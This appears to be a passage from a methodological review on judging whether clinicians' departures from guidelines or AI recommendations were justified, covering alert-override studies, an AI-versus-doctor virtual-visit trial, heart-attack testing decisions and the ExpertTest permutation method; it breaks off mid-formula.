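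The doctors also had little to gain from a false entry. Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* reports a warning that the findings could differ where money is involved. Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework pays family doctors for meeting targets and lets them exclude some patients from the count. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, found that doctors can game these exclusions. Excluded patients were slightly more likely to be old, poor or ill with several conditions, and were more likely to die in the following year. However, honest exclusions could produce the same pattern, since a doctor might reasonably decide not to give a dying patient a cholesterol drug. Doctors who know that their reasons will count in a comparison with an AI also stand to gain from giving a good excuse.

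Some systems collect override reasons that contain no information. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.2 million alerts that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals had overridden. The software required clinicians to pick a reason from a menu. In 37.7% of cases they picked "no overridden reason selected", and in 43.3% "physician approved override", which only restates what happened. They entered free text for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". An evaluator should ignore menu choices like these and look for a fact about the patient that someone could check.

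### Later review of the chart

If nobody recorded the visit or asked for a reason, other clinicians can still read the chart and judge whether the departure made sense. The largest body of such evidence concerns medication alerts, which warn doctors that a drug they are ordering may interact with another or that the patient may be allergic to it. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was wide even within a single type of alert.

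| Type of alert | Share overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

One reason for the spread is that alerts vary in quality. Alsaidan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who may get several duplicate-drug warnings when ordering 9 mg of warfarin as a combination of tablets of different strengths. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80% of all alerts at the Saudi hospitals. Where a system produces many such warnings, nearly every override will be appropriate. A hospital that has switched off its useless alerts will have a lower rate of appropriate overrides, even if its doctors are just as careful.

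The reviewers' criteria also differed, because each study had its own. The most common reasons for overriding included "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this before". Reviewers who accept a promise to monitor will report a higher rate of appropriate overrides than reviewers who check whether a blood test followed. Differences between kinds of hospital ward can't fully explain the variation, since reviewers in two studies of intensive care units judged that 27% and 87.5% of kidney alerts were appropriately overridden.

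Reviewers within the same study agreed very well, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97 in the studies that reported them. People who apply the same written criteria to the same chart ought to agree, so a high kappa shows that the criteria were clear. Two studies can both have high kappas and still reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of override.

The term "appropriate" is also easy to misread. An override is appropriate if the warning was pointless, even when the doctor dismissed it without reading it. If a doctor acts on something that never reached the chart, the override may appear inappropriate. Chart review can show whether a choice was defensible on the recorded facts, which helps catch bad rules and errors in the log, but it can't show whether the doctor had unrecorded information.

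### Treating overrides as preferences

In *Learning from Disagreement*, published in April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues propose using clinicians' overrides to train AI systems. They argue that a clinician who rejects a recommendation and does something else has expressed a preference between the two, much like the human raters whose comparisons developers use to train language models. A clinician may override a recommendation for any of five reasons they distinguish: knowing something about the patient that the system doesn't, disagreeing on the same information, lacking time or staff, following a local protocol, or lacking the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation. Only some of these reasons bear on whether the recommendation was good. When nurses refer heart patients to a cardiologist because they have never started anyone on the recommended drug, their referrals are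 not evidence against the drug.

To allow for this, Singh and colleagues give more weight to more capable clinicians. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) · [R(a′) − R(r)])

Here R is the value of an action given the patient's recorded state and how the clinic is paid, and σ turns any number into a probability. κ now stands for the clinician's capability, not agreement between coders. Higher capability raises β, so the model learns more from that clinician's choices.

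The weak point is that clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system has to infer the reasons from patterns. Many overrides in the alert studies look like habit or fatigue, and someone who types "CCCC" to dismiss a warning probably hasn't compared two treatments. None of the five reasons quite covers a clinician who never considered the recommendation. The closest is lack of time, but Singh and colleagues describe clinicians who lack time as agreeing in principle. They do discuss the opposite habit, using an invented clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking about them.

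They reply that managing chronic illness differs from responding to one-off alerts, because clinicians see the same patients repeatedly and can see the outcomes. This may help, but they also estimate that each clinician would respond to about 400 to 600 recommendations a week, which seems likely to cause fatigue.

Inferring capability creates a further difficulty because the method rates clinicians as capable if the current model predicts their choices well. Suppose one doctor overrides at random and another overrides whenever a patient looks unsteady. If nobody records unsteadiness, the model can predict neither doctor's choices. It may then rate both as incapable and learn little from either, even though the second doctor's choices would be the most useful to learn from. Singh and colleagues propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes, but warn that this requires careful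 causal analysis. They have not yet reported tests of the framework's predictions.

### Doctors and an AI in 461 virtual visits

Zeltzer and colleagues compared an AI directly with doctors, in a study that shows what information each had. The AI asked patients about 25 questions by chat, over about five minutes, and also had their medical records. The doctors could see all of this and then saw and spoke to the patient by video, which gave them information the AI lacked. They could also scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, though nobody knows how often they did.

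Four experienced doctors reviewed the cases, spending about 20 minutes on each. They read the chat answers, a transcript of the video visit, and both sets of decisions, but they did not see the video, so they could not tell how the patient looked. Two reviewers independently scored each case as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful, and a third joined them if their scores were more than one level apart. They rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations optimal and 2.8% potentially harmful, compared with 67.1% and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions.

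The scale somewhat favoured following the rule. Its definition of "optimal" included following guidelines, and one example of a merely "reasonable" decision was treating a probably viral sore throat, contrary to guidelines. Reviewers were instructed to judge departures in context, for example by considering a patient's travel plans. But a doctor whose reason was never mentioned in the conversation would have lost a point for departing, while this was seldom a risk for the AI, which is partly built on guidelines.

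The reviewers' reasons are more informative than their totals. Zeltzer and colleagues list these reasons for 111 disagreements in which one side scored higher and at least one side's decision was inadequate or harmful. The AI scored higher in 64% of them and the doctors in 36%. In 6.2% of the 111, the doctor scored higher because the patient's story changed between the chat and the call, for instance to include a recent COVID-19 infection. In another 4.4%, the doctor saw something on video that contradicted the AI's diagnosis, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. These two groups make up about 30% of the cases in which the doctor scored higher. For most of the rest, the reviewers gave reasons that did not depend on new information, such as the doctor's decision not to send a healthy young person with COVID-19 to an emergency department. So in this clinic unrecorded information gave the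 doctors a real but fairly small advantage, at least as far as reviewers could tell from transcripts.

It might be larger elsewhere. The study covered only symptoms for which the AI had already proved accurate, and left out 133 visits in which the AI was too unsure to give a full recommendation. K Health, the company that makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees conducted the adjudication. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the AI because its format looked so different from the doctors'. These are reasons to be cautious about the overall ranking, but they matter less for the finding that doctors adapted better to new information, since any bias towards the AI would have worked against that finding.

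A cleaner comparison would give the clinician and the AI the same information. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care* describes a trial in which, before the visit, patients answered seven questions about matters such as trouble taking medication or getting to appointments. Their answers appeared in the clinician's note at the start of the visit. An evaluator could pass the same answers to the AI. Any remaining advantage for the clinician would then have to come from the conversation, from looking at the patient, or from better reasoning.

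### Hindsight and late explanations

To protect reviewers from hindsight, evaluators need to cut the chart off at the moment of the decision. Hiding the outcome field isn't enough, because later parts of the chart also reveal the outcome, for example through a referral to stroke rehabilitation.

Asking the doctor afterwards has a similar problem. A doctor who reads the chart a year later and sees that a guideline recommended the drug will look for a reason for not prescribing it, and may sincerely remember one that played no part at the time. Admissions of oversight are more believable, because doctors have little to gain by inventing them. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, specialists described nine cases in which they realised only in hindsight that they had overlooked a patient's circumstances.

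Two precautions make late explanations more useful. First, the interviewer can ask both about cases where the doctor followed the guideline and about cases where the doctor departed from it, without saying which are in dispute. If the doctor recalls equally striking facts about both groups, those facts don't explain the departures. Second, the interviewer can look for traces that a true explanation would have left. A doctor who was worried about falls may have ordered a walking frame or warned the patient's daughter. Such a trace supports the explanation, but its absence proves little because doctors leave so much out of their notes.

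### A protocol for adjudication

The following procedure draws on the methods and weaknesses of these studies.

1. Review every departure, plus a random sample of cases in which the human and the AI agreed. Zeltzer and colleagues reviewed all 199 disagreements and 85 of the 262 agreements. The sample of agreements is the only way to find cases like those in the recorder studies, where following the rule was the mistake.

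2. Give reviewers everything that existed when the human decided, including notes, recordings and reasons entered at the time, and nothing from later. Keep explanations collected afterwards in a separate file, and show them only after the reviewer has given a verdict without them.

3. Rewrite both decisions in the same format and wording, and present them in random order without saying which is the AI's. Reviewers may still guess from the content, so ask them to guess and report how often they were right. They should have no stake in the result.

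4. Collect verdicts in two rounds. In the first, reviewers see only the record that the AI had. In the second, they also see the recovered material. If a reviewer thinks a departure was wrong in the first round and right in the second, the recovered information made the difference. If the reviewer already thought it was right in the first round, the problem lies with the rule or with how the AI applied it.

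5. Offer four verdicts: justified, unjustified, error in the log, and undecidable. Require reviewers to name the fact that decided each case. "Undecidable" means that the evidence doesn't show which choice was better, and reviewers should not use it for two choices that were equally good. Persell's panel had an "uncertain" category and used it about as often as "inappropriate", so a form without one would have forced a guess in a large share of the contested cases.

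6. Have two people judge each case independently, and calculate kappa from their verdicts before they discuss it. The kappa of 0.756 that Zeltzer and colleagues report is for final scores, which some reviewers gave after a discussion. Report agreement separately for departures, because easy cases can hide disagreement on hard ones: their reviewers needed a third opinion in 2 of the 85 agreements and 114 of the 199 disagreements. If reviewers still disagree after discussion, record the case as undecidable instead of letting a majority settle it.

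## Checking medical departures against later outcomes

When nothing in the chart, the notes or the doctor's memory explains a departure, reviewers can't tell whether it was an error. The patient's later outcome may still be on record. One outcome proves little, but the outcomes of many similar patients can show whether doctors had good reason to depart from what the record suggested.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, applied this idea to doctors' decisions about whether to test emergency patients for a heart attack. They used an algorithm only to find groups of patients whose doctors might have made mistakes, and then used the patients' outcomes to judge whether the doctors had.

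### The decision and the data

A heart attack here means a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. The definitive test is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into those arteries and injects a dye that shows up on X-ray. The cardiologist can open any blockage during the same procedure with a small metal tube called a stent. Catheterisation costs about $28,000 and occasionally causes a stroke. Doctors can start with a stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion and costs about $4,000, but a positive result still leads to catheterisation.

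The data cover 246,265 emergency department visits at a large US teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients who were unlikely to benefit from invasive treatment, such as those aged 80 or over and those with dementia or advanced cancer. Doctors ordered a test in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery and were counted as positive results in the study.

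The algorithm learned from the tested patients to predict who would test positive. It used 16,405 variables available when the patient arrived, including two years of diagnoses and laboratory results and the main symptom the triage nurse recorded. These variables are X, and U is everything the doctor learned during the visit, including how the patient looked and what an X-ray showed. The rule is to test only patients with a high predicted risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained the algorithm on three-quarters of the patients and report most results for the remaining quarter.

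### What the doctors knew and the algorithm did not

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the riskiest of five groups. The cut-offs divide the tested patients equally among the groups, so the riskiest group contains far less than a fifth of all patients. An evaluator who used the algorithm as the answer key would count the decisions not to test the other 61.7% as mistakes.

According to the algorithm's predictions, testing the high-risk untested patients would have produced 2,738 positive results, compared with 266 from the doctors' own tests. If the predictions were right, the doctors were missing about nine in ten blockages, but research from before testing became widespread estimated the missed share at between 2% and 11%. More likely, the algorithm greatly overestimated the risk of the patients whom doctors chose not to test.

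Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check this because they had one piece of U for some patients. Doctors had ordered an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 29.4% of visits, and the algorithm had not used it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's appendix (2021) compares patients with the same predicted risk. When the ECG showed ST elevation, a pattern typical of a heart attack, doctors were 7.2 percentage points more likely to order a test, and the test was 24.7 points more likely to be positive. The doctors were departing from the algorithm's predictions for a good reason, based on information the algorithm did not have.

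A second model then combined the algorithm's predictions with the ECG recordings. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG, and for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. New information would normally raise some predictions and lower others. Nearly all of these fell because the algorithm had learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, often because something looked wrong, and was then applied to patients with no such signs.

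The ECG may not explain the whole drop. The second model was also trained on untested patients, using later adverse events in place of test results, and one of its inputs was whether the doctor had ordered a test. Either change could lower the predictions for untested patients even if their ECGs contained nothing useful. The comparison of patients with and without ST elevation is therefore better evidence that doctors had useful information.

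*Battling Antibiotic Resistance* (2019) found a similar advantage where the laboratory result arrives whether or not the doctor has already prescribed. Among patients with the same predicted risk of a bacterial infection, those whom doctors treated before seeing the result were more likely to be infected.

### Evidence that many departures were still mistakes

Nobody knows what a test would have shown in the untested patients, which is the problem of selective outcomes. But an untreated blockage tends to cause harm later, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted adverse events in the 30 days after each visit: a late diagnosis of heart damage confirmed by a blood test, a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or death. They left out untested patients who already had signs of heart damage during the visit, assuming the doctor had noticed the problem and had a reason not to pursue it.

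The threshold for comparison was 2%, which comes from the decision rules that emergency doctors use. If more than 2% of a group of untested patients have an adverse event within 30 days, clinicians generally accept that the group should have been tested. Among all eligible untested patients the rate was 1.1%, which is too low to justify testing them all.

In the riskiest tenth, however, 15.6% of the untested patients had an adverse event. This tenth contains only 0.15% of the untested patients, or roughly 90 visits and 14 events. The next tenth has more untested patients, and their rate was 6.8%. Together the two tenths contain about 540 untested visits with a rate of 8.3%, still four times the threshold.

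The table shows both kinds of departure. Its last column comes from the 2021 appendix, which gives a lower rate for the riskiest patients than the paper's 2023 revision does.

| Predicted risk | Share of patients tested | Share of tests positive | Cost of testing per life-year gained | Untested patients with an adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.2% | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 0.8% |
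| Second fifth | 1.7% | 3.6% | $318,603 | 0.6% |
| Third fifth | 4.7% | 7.0% | $192,482 | 1.1% |
| Fourth fifth | 8.8% | 16.8% | $114,146 | 2.7% |
| Highest fifth | 38.3% | 42.9% | $46,017 | 5.9% |

If doctors had left the high-risk patients untested because they could see that the risk was actually low, few of those patients would have had adverse events. The rate of adverse events was high, so private information about risk cannot justify leaving the group as a whole untested.

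Later outcomes don't rule out the possibility that doctors had unrecorded information about whether a patient was suitable for treatment. A doctor may have recognised a probable heart attack but seen that the patient was too frail for catheterisation, or the patient may have refused it. Such patients would have many adverse events even if every decision was right.

Counting death from any cause as an event is also a problem. Patients the algorithm rates as high-risk may be sicker in general, and some would have died within a month even with clear arteries. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume in their model that the rate of such unrelated events is the same for everyone.

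### Patients whose doctors suspected nothing

To deal with the question of suitability, Mullainathan and Obermeyer relied on the fact that doctors order an ECG for anyone they even slightly suspect of having a heart attack. They also order a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Both tests are cheap and safe, and they are useful even if the patient can't have a stent, because the results affect which drugs to give and how closely to monitor the patient. A doctor who recognised a heart attack in a frail patient would therefore still have ordered them. If an untested patient had no ECG, the doctor probably never suspected a heart attack.

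In the riskiest quarter of patients, 19.1% had neither an ECG nor a test for blockage, and their rate of adverse events was 4.3%. The rate was 7.5% among all patients in that quarter who were not tested for blockage, and 6.6% among the untested patients who also had no troponin test. Doctors had therefore seen the danger in some of the high-risk untested patients, but the rates remained above 2% after those patients were removed.

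In the riskiest fifth, the rate is less clearly above 2% without an ECG than without a troponin test. The appendix gives 4.2% without an ECG, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so a true rate of 2% would not be surprising. Without a troponin test, the rate was 6.3%, with a standard error of 1.7 points.

Age is another piece of evidence. The untested patients whom the study flags as needing a test averaged 58.5 years old, close to the average of 57.8 for patients whom doctors did test. Patients with a recorded reason against treatment averaged 68.5. If the flagged patients had been too frail to treat, they would probably have been older.

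### Shifts that tested more

More direct evidence would come from testing some high-risk patients at random and seeing whether they lived longer. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had no such experiment, but the hospital's staffing approximated one, because a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on which triage team is working when the patient arrives. These teams, made up mostly of nurses, see patients first and differ in what they notice and pass on to the doctor. One nurse may report that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another may assume the sweating is due to the weather.

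The analysis covers 123,289 first visits. For each patient, it uses the share of other patients on the same shift who had a test as a measure of how readily that shift tested. It compares shifts after adjusting for the year, the week, the day, the hour and the patient's predicted risk. On average, arriving on a shift that tested more made no significant difference to health. For patients in the riskiest fifth, though, mortality over the following year was 2.5 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of 32%. (Elsewhere the paper puts it at 2.6 points, or 34%.)

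This result is a better answer to the objection about suitability than the ECG check, because testing patients who can't benefit from treatment would not lower their mortality. It also helps address the problem of unrelated deaths, because a test for blockage would not prevent them.

The comparison between shifts depends on two assumptions: that similar patients arrive on every shift, and that a shift affects survival only through testing. Patients on different shifts were alike in age, sex, race and income, and differed very slightly in predicted risk. The second assumption is harder to check. A nurse who notices sweating may notice other things too, and a more attentive team could save lives in ways unrelated to catheterisation. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such a team should also help patients with a low predicted risk, and they found no benefit for those patients. But low-risk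 patients seldom die within a year, so a benefit from better care would be harder to detect in their mortality.

The effect also looks too large to come from the additional tests alone. Even in the quarter of shifts with the most testing, only 32.3% of the riskiest patients were tested, and fewer than half of the tests in this risk group found a blockage. The study's cost calculations assume that treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%. On those figures, extra tests for a minority of patients should not cut the whole group's mortality by a third. The 25% may be too low, since it comes from trials in which the comparison patients had a diagnosis and heart drugs, while a patient with a missed heart attack has neither. Chance is another possible explanation, because the estimate behind the one-year result is only about two standard errors from zero. The data are better evidence that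 more testing helped high-risk patients than of how much it helped them.

The number of patients who should have had a test is even less certain. If everyone in the riskiest fifth had arrived on a shift in the highest quarter for testing, doctors would have ordered about 16% more tests than they did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also give an upper figure of 99.5% more, but it assumes that untested patients would have had the same results as tested patients with the same predicted risk. Their ECG analysis shows why that figure is likely to be too high. Neither figure implies that every high-risk patient needed a test, and the experiment provides no evidence about patients whom doctors would not have tested on any shift.

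### Tests that were not worth doing

Overtesting is easier to establish than undertesting, because every tested patient has a result. In the lowest-risk tenth of tested patients, about 1% of tests were positive, compared with 55% in the highest-risk tenth. Whatever the doctors saw in these low-risk patients did not predict a blockage. At a common limit of $150,000 per life-year gained, 62% of all tests were not worth their cost. Testing as a whole cost $89,714 per life-year, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed this.

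Mullainathan and Obermeyer conclude that the doctors misjudged risk. The departures could instead reflect a difference in aims, since a hospital that earns money from each test gives its staff a reason to test too often. That incentive could explain the wasted tests, but it would make doctors more willing to test every patient, so it doesn't explain why the same doctors left high-risk patients untested.

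Some of the misjudgment involved recorded information. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test, but their tests were only about 3 points more likely to be positive. Doctors seem to have given too much weight to chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack, and too little to past laboratory results and vital signs. An evaluator can make the same comparison on any log. If a recorded feature strongly predicts departures but barely predicts outcomes, the departures it accounts for are probably errors. This is only suggestive, because a recorded symptom may go along with something unrecorded that also affected the decision.

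### The test in general form

The method needs a group of cases that the evaluator has defined using X alone, such as all patients above a certain predicted risk. For people on whom the human acted, the group contains mistakes if

share of positive results < cost of testing / (benefit of treating a positive case − cost of treating it).

If the benefit of treating a positive case, minus the cost of treatment, is eight times the cost of a test, testing is worthwhile only when more than one test in eight is positive. In the heart attack study, the limit of $150,000 per life-year corresponds to 12% of tests being positive.

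For people whom the human passed over, the group contains mistakes if

rate of adverse events > μ + ζ · b*.

Here μ is the rate of adverse events among people without the condition, ζ is the extra risk from leaving the condition untreated, and b* is the chance of having the condition above which a test is worthwhile. With invented values of μ = 0.5%, ζ = 15% and b* = 10%, the threshold is 2%. Like the misranking test for bail judges, the argument relies on averaging. If the human had rightly judged that everyone left untested was below b*, the group's adverse event rate would stay under the threshold.

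An evaluator should choose an outcome that appears in the data whether or not the human acted. Deaths in a national register meet this requirement, but hospital diagnoses only partly do, because doctors find more heart problems in patients who are already in hospital for a test. For that reason, Mullainathan and Obermeyer ignored diagnoses from the first 30 days when they compared shifts. The outcome should also be a consequence of the condition in question. If the group is so ill that 3% would have an adverse event even without the condition, the threshold in the example rises from 2% to 4.5%.

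The threshold usually has to come from elsewhere, because nobody knows μ or ζ. Doctors can't easily object to the 2% threshold, because it is their own standard. But it measures whether they live up to accepted practice, which may itself be too cautious or too lax. A survey found that emergency doctors would tolerate missing up to 1% of heart attacks, while the cost limit of $150,000 per life-year implies an adverse event rate of a little over 3%. As a group, the riskiest untested patients exceed all of these thresholds, though those without an ECG exceed the highest only narrowly.

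Even a clear result does not rule out every unrecorded reason. For patients like the 81-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, a high rate of strokes among those sent home without an anticoagulant would show that their doctors had not spotted a hidden low risk of stroke. But the doctors might still have seen a high risk of bleeding. To test that, an evaluator could look for a cheap step, comparable to the ECG, that a doctor who recognised the stroke risk would take even while withholding the drug. An early appointment to reconsider the prescription might work.

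The verdict also applies to the group, not to individual patients. In the riskiest tenth, 15.6% of the untested patients had an adverse event and 84% did not. Some of the 84% may have had a blockage that caused no adverse event within 30 days, and doctors may have been right to send others home. An evaluator comparing doctors with an AI therefore can't treat 15.6% as the share of departures that were unjustified.

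### Other hospitals and later work

The main results come from one highly ranked hospital, which may not be typical. Its records also omit later events treated elsewhere, and an unrelated large hospital is two blocks away. Deaths are an exception because they come from Social Security data. The missing events make the measured rates too low, so the evidence against the doctors is weaker than it would be with complete records.

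Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated part of the analysis on about 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the US. They found that 52.6% of tests were not worth their cost, which suggests that over-testing is common. Their evidence on missed patients is weaker here. They couldn't check patients' suitability because insurance claims don't show who had an ECG or a troponin test, and the data also had no shift times. Of the untested patients, 5.3% had an adverse event, partly because these patients were older and sicker. With a 2% threshold, leaving even the average patient untested would look like a mistake, so a threshold set for one population can't simply be applied to another.

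In a more recent study, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG-reading models on catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. They scored each model by the probability that it would rank a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, with 0.5 equal to chance. The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterised patients. Among patients whom doctors had not sent for catheterisation, they scored between 0.381 and 0.478 at predicting adverse events, which means they tended to rank those patients in the wrong order.

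This happens because of how doctors choose whom to test. They usually catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else, such as the symptoms or a blood test, has alarmed them. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore go along with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns to treat it as a warning sign, which it isn't in untested patients. Models that Schubert and colleagues trained on types of heart attack more directly linked to ECG changes did much better among untested patients, with scores from 0.680 to 0.709.

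An evaluator can look for this problem by checking whether adverse events among the people passed over become more common as predicted risk rises. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data they broadly do, from 0.8% in the lowest-risk fifth to 5.9% in the highest. Where they don't, an evaluator who relies on the algorithm will examine the wrong groups and may miss real mistakes. As long as the evaluator judges each group by its outcomes, a poor algorithm does not by itself make good decisions look like mistakes, because the two conditions apply to any group, however the evaluator found it.

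## Testing whether human choices carry unrecorded information

Doctors can make mistakes with a group of patients and still know useful things about them that aren't in the record. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could show this for heart attacks because they had one such piece of information, the ECG, for some of the patients. An evaluator usually has nothing comparable. Alur and colleagues devised ExpertTest, which can detect that people used unrecorded information even if nobody knows what it was.

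### Swapping the human choices

The test starts from the *null hypothesis* that the human's choices carry no information beyond the record. If Y is the outcome and Ŷ is the human's choice, treated as a prediction of the outcome, the null hypothesis is

Y ⟂ Ŷ | X

Under the null hypothesis, knowing what the human chose doesn't help predict the outcome among cases with the same record X. Suppose a doctor admits one of two patients with identical charts and sends the other home. If the null hypothesis is true, she was just as likely to do the reverse, and her choices would have fitted the outcomes equally well on average.

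The procedure has four steps.

1. Pair up the cases whose records are closest, using no case twice.
2. Calculate the human's loss on these cases, for example the share of wrong choices.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two human choices and leave the records and outcomes where they are. Then calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled logs with a lower loss than the real one, with a coin toss to settle each tie.

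If the human used only the record, the real log should do about as well as the shuffled ones. If hardly any shuffled log does better than the real one, the human was probably telling apart cases that look the same in the record. The evaluator doesn't need a model of how the human decides or a particular algorithm to compare with. When the test rejects the null hypothesis, the human has information that no algorithm restricted to X could supply.

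### Ten pairs by hand

When choices and outcomes are yes-or-no, a swap changes the loss only if the two cases in a pair differ in both choice and outcome. Suppose an evaluator finds 10 such pairs with exactly matching records. In each pair, one patient turned out to need hospital care and the other didn't, and the doctor admitted one and discharged the other. In 9 of the 10 pairs, she admitted the patient who needed it.

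Under the null hypothesis, each pair is a coin toss. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely combinations of swaps, 1 has all ten pairs right and 10 have exactly nine right. The chance of doing at least as well as the doctor is therefore 11/1,024, or about 0.011. Alur and colleagues count only half of the combinations that tie her score, which gives (1 + 5)/1,024, or about 0.006. Either way, she probably saw something that wasn't in the charts.

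Both patients in a pair have the same record, so the rule prescribes the same thing for both. The doctor must therefore have departed from it for exactly one of them. She made the right choice for 18 of the 20 patients, while the rule was right for 10, whichever option it prescribed.

However, the result does not show that any particular departure was justified. A doctor who chose at random would get about five of the ten pairs right, so some of her nine correct choices may be luck, and the calculation doesn't show which. The test also ignores departures in pairs where both patients had the same outcome.

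The test can easily miss real expertise when the sample is small. Alur and colleagues simulated data in which the two cases in every pair differed in both the outcome and the person's choice. With 150 pairs, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a person who got 60% of the pairs right. With 25 pairs, the person had to get about 75% right for the same chance of detection.

### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

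Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which guidelines recommend for this decision, adds up points from nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or fainted with the bleed. Scores run from 0 to 23, and guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

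An outcome counted as adverse if the patient needed an urgent procedure in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and came back with bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. In the table, admission counts as a prediction of an adverse outcome.

| Who decides | Share admitted | Correct overall | Adverse cases admitted | Other cases sent home |
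|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score is only arguably better than the doctors, because missing a dangerous bleed is worse than a needless night in hospital. On these rounded figures, admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have avoided roughly 190 needless admissions but missed perhaps 15 more patients with an adverse outcome. A hospital might not want that exchange, but an evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would prefer the score.

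For the test, Alur and colleagues matched patients in pairs on the nine inputs and shuffled the doctors' decisions 1,000 times. Both patients in a pair had identical inputs, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

| Pairs matched | Pairs that differed in both decision and outcome | Of these, doctors right | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 (83%) | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 0.003 |
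| 500 | 23 | 21 (91%) | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 (95%) | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 (94%) | below 0.001 |

Among 1,000 identical pairs, only 44 differed in both decision and outcome, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. A thousand shuffles can't produce a p-value much below 0.001, but if each of the 44 choices were a coin toss, the exact probability of a result this good would be less than one in ten billion. If 4.4% of pairs differ in both ways, an evaluator would need about 3,400 matched pairs to find 150 that can affect the result.

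How much worse a missed bleed is than a needless admission doesn't affect which log does better, because each swap that changes the loss either adds one error of each kind or removes one of each kind. This avoids one of the disputes about aims that complicate other methods.

"Unrecorded" here means missing from the nine inputs, though the information may still be in the chart. For example, the score omits anticoagulants, which make bleeding worse and which a doctor can ask about. If the chart lists the patient's drugs, an AI that reads the whole chart would have that information too. An evaluator should therefore match cases on everything the AI under test can read.

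Researchers can also match cases on the AI's own output. When Alur and colleagues paired patients by total score instead of by the nine inputs, the results were almost the same. Matches are much easier to find this way, but passing the test then shows only that a doctor adds something to this score, not that she had unrecorded information. She could pass by making better use of recorded facts that the score handles badly.

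### How a worse predictor can add information

The earlier toy model shows how the doctors can have mediocre accuracy and still have unrecorded information. In that model, the algorithm predicts X, and the expert registers only the signs of X and U. Alur and colleagues drew X uniformly from −2 to 2 and U uniformly from −1 to 1, and gave the noise in the outcome and in the expert's predictions a variance of 1 each.

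The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33, of which 1 comes from noise in the outcome and 0.33 from missing U. The expert's is 2.67, of which 1 comes from the same noise, 1 from the expert's own inconsistency, and 0.33 each from reducing X and U to their signs. Even after the best possible linear rescaling, the expert's error is 1.92.

The expert is therefore much less accurate, but also learning the sign of U would reduce the algorithm's error from 1.33 to 1.08. In 100 simulated logs of 1,000 cases each, ExpertTest detected the expert's use of U 94% of the time. When Alur and colleagues matched the cases on U as well, so that the expert had no unrecorded information, the test gave a false positive 3% of the time.

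An evaluator can compare accuracy to choose between the human and the AI when only one of them can decide. A positive ExpertTest result is a reason to look for a way to combine their judgments, or to find out what unrecorded information the human uses and start recording it.

### Two ways to get a false positive

The test can give a wrong result if the paired patients are poorly matched. Suppose an evaluator pairs a patient whose haemoglobin is 7 with one whose haemoglobin is 12. A doctor who reads the chart will admit the first and discharge the second, and swapping those decisions will lower her measured performance. The evaluator will then attribute the drop to unrecorded information, even though the difference in haemoglobin is recorded in X.

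Alur and colleagues simulated this with an expert who used only three recorded numbers. They had 500 cases, and when they paired all of them, so that many pairs were poor matches, the test wrongly found unrecorded information every time. Their theorem shows how quickly small mismatches can add up. With L pairs and K shuffles, the chance of a false positive at significance level α is at most

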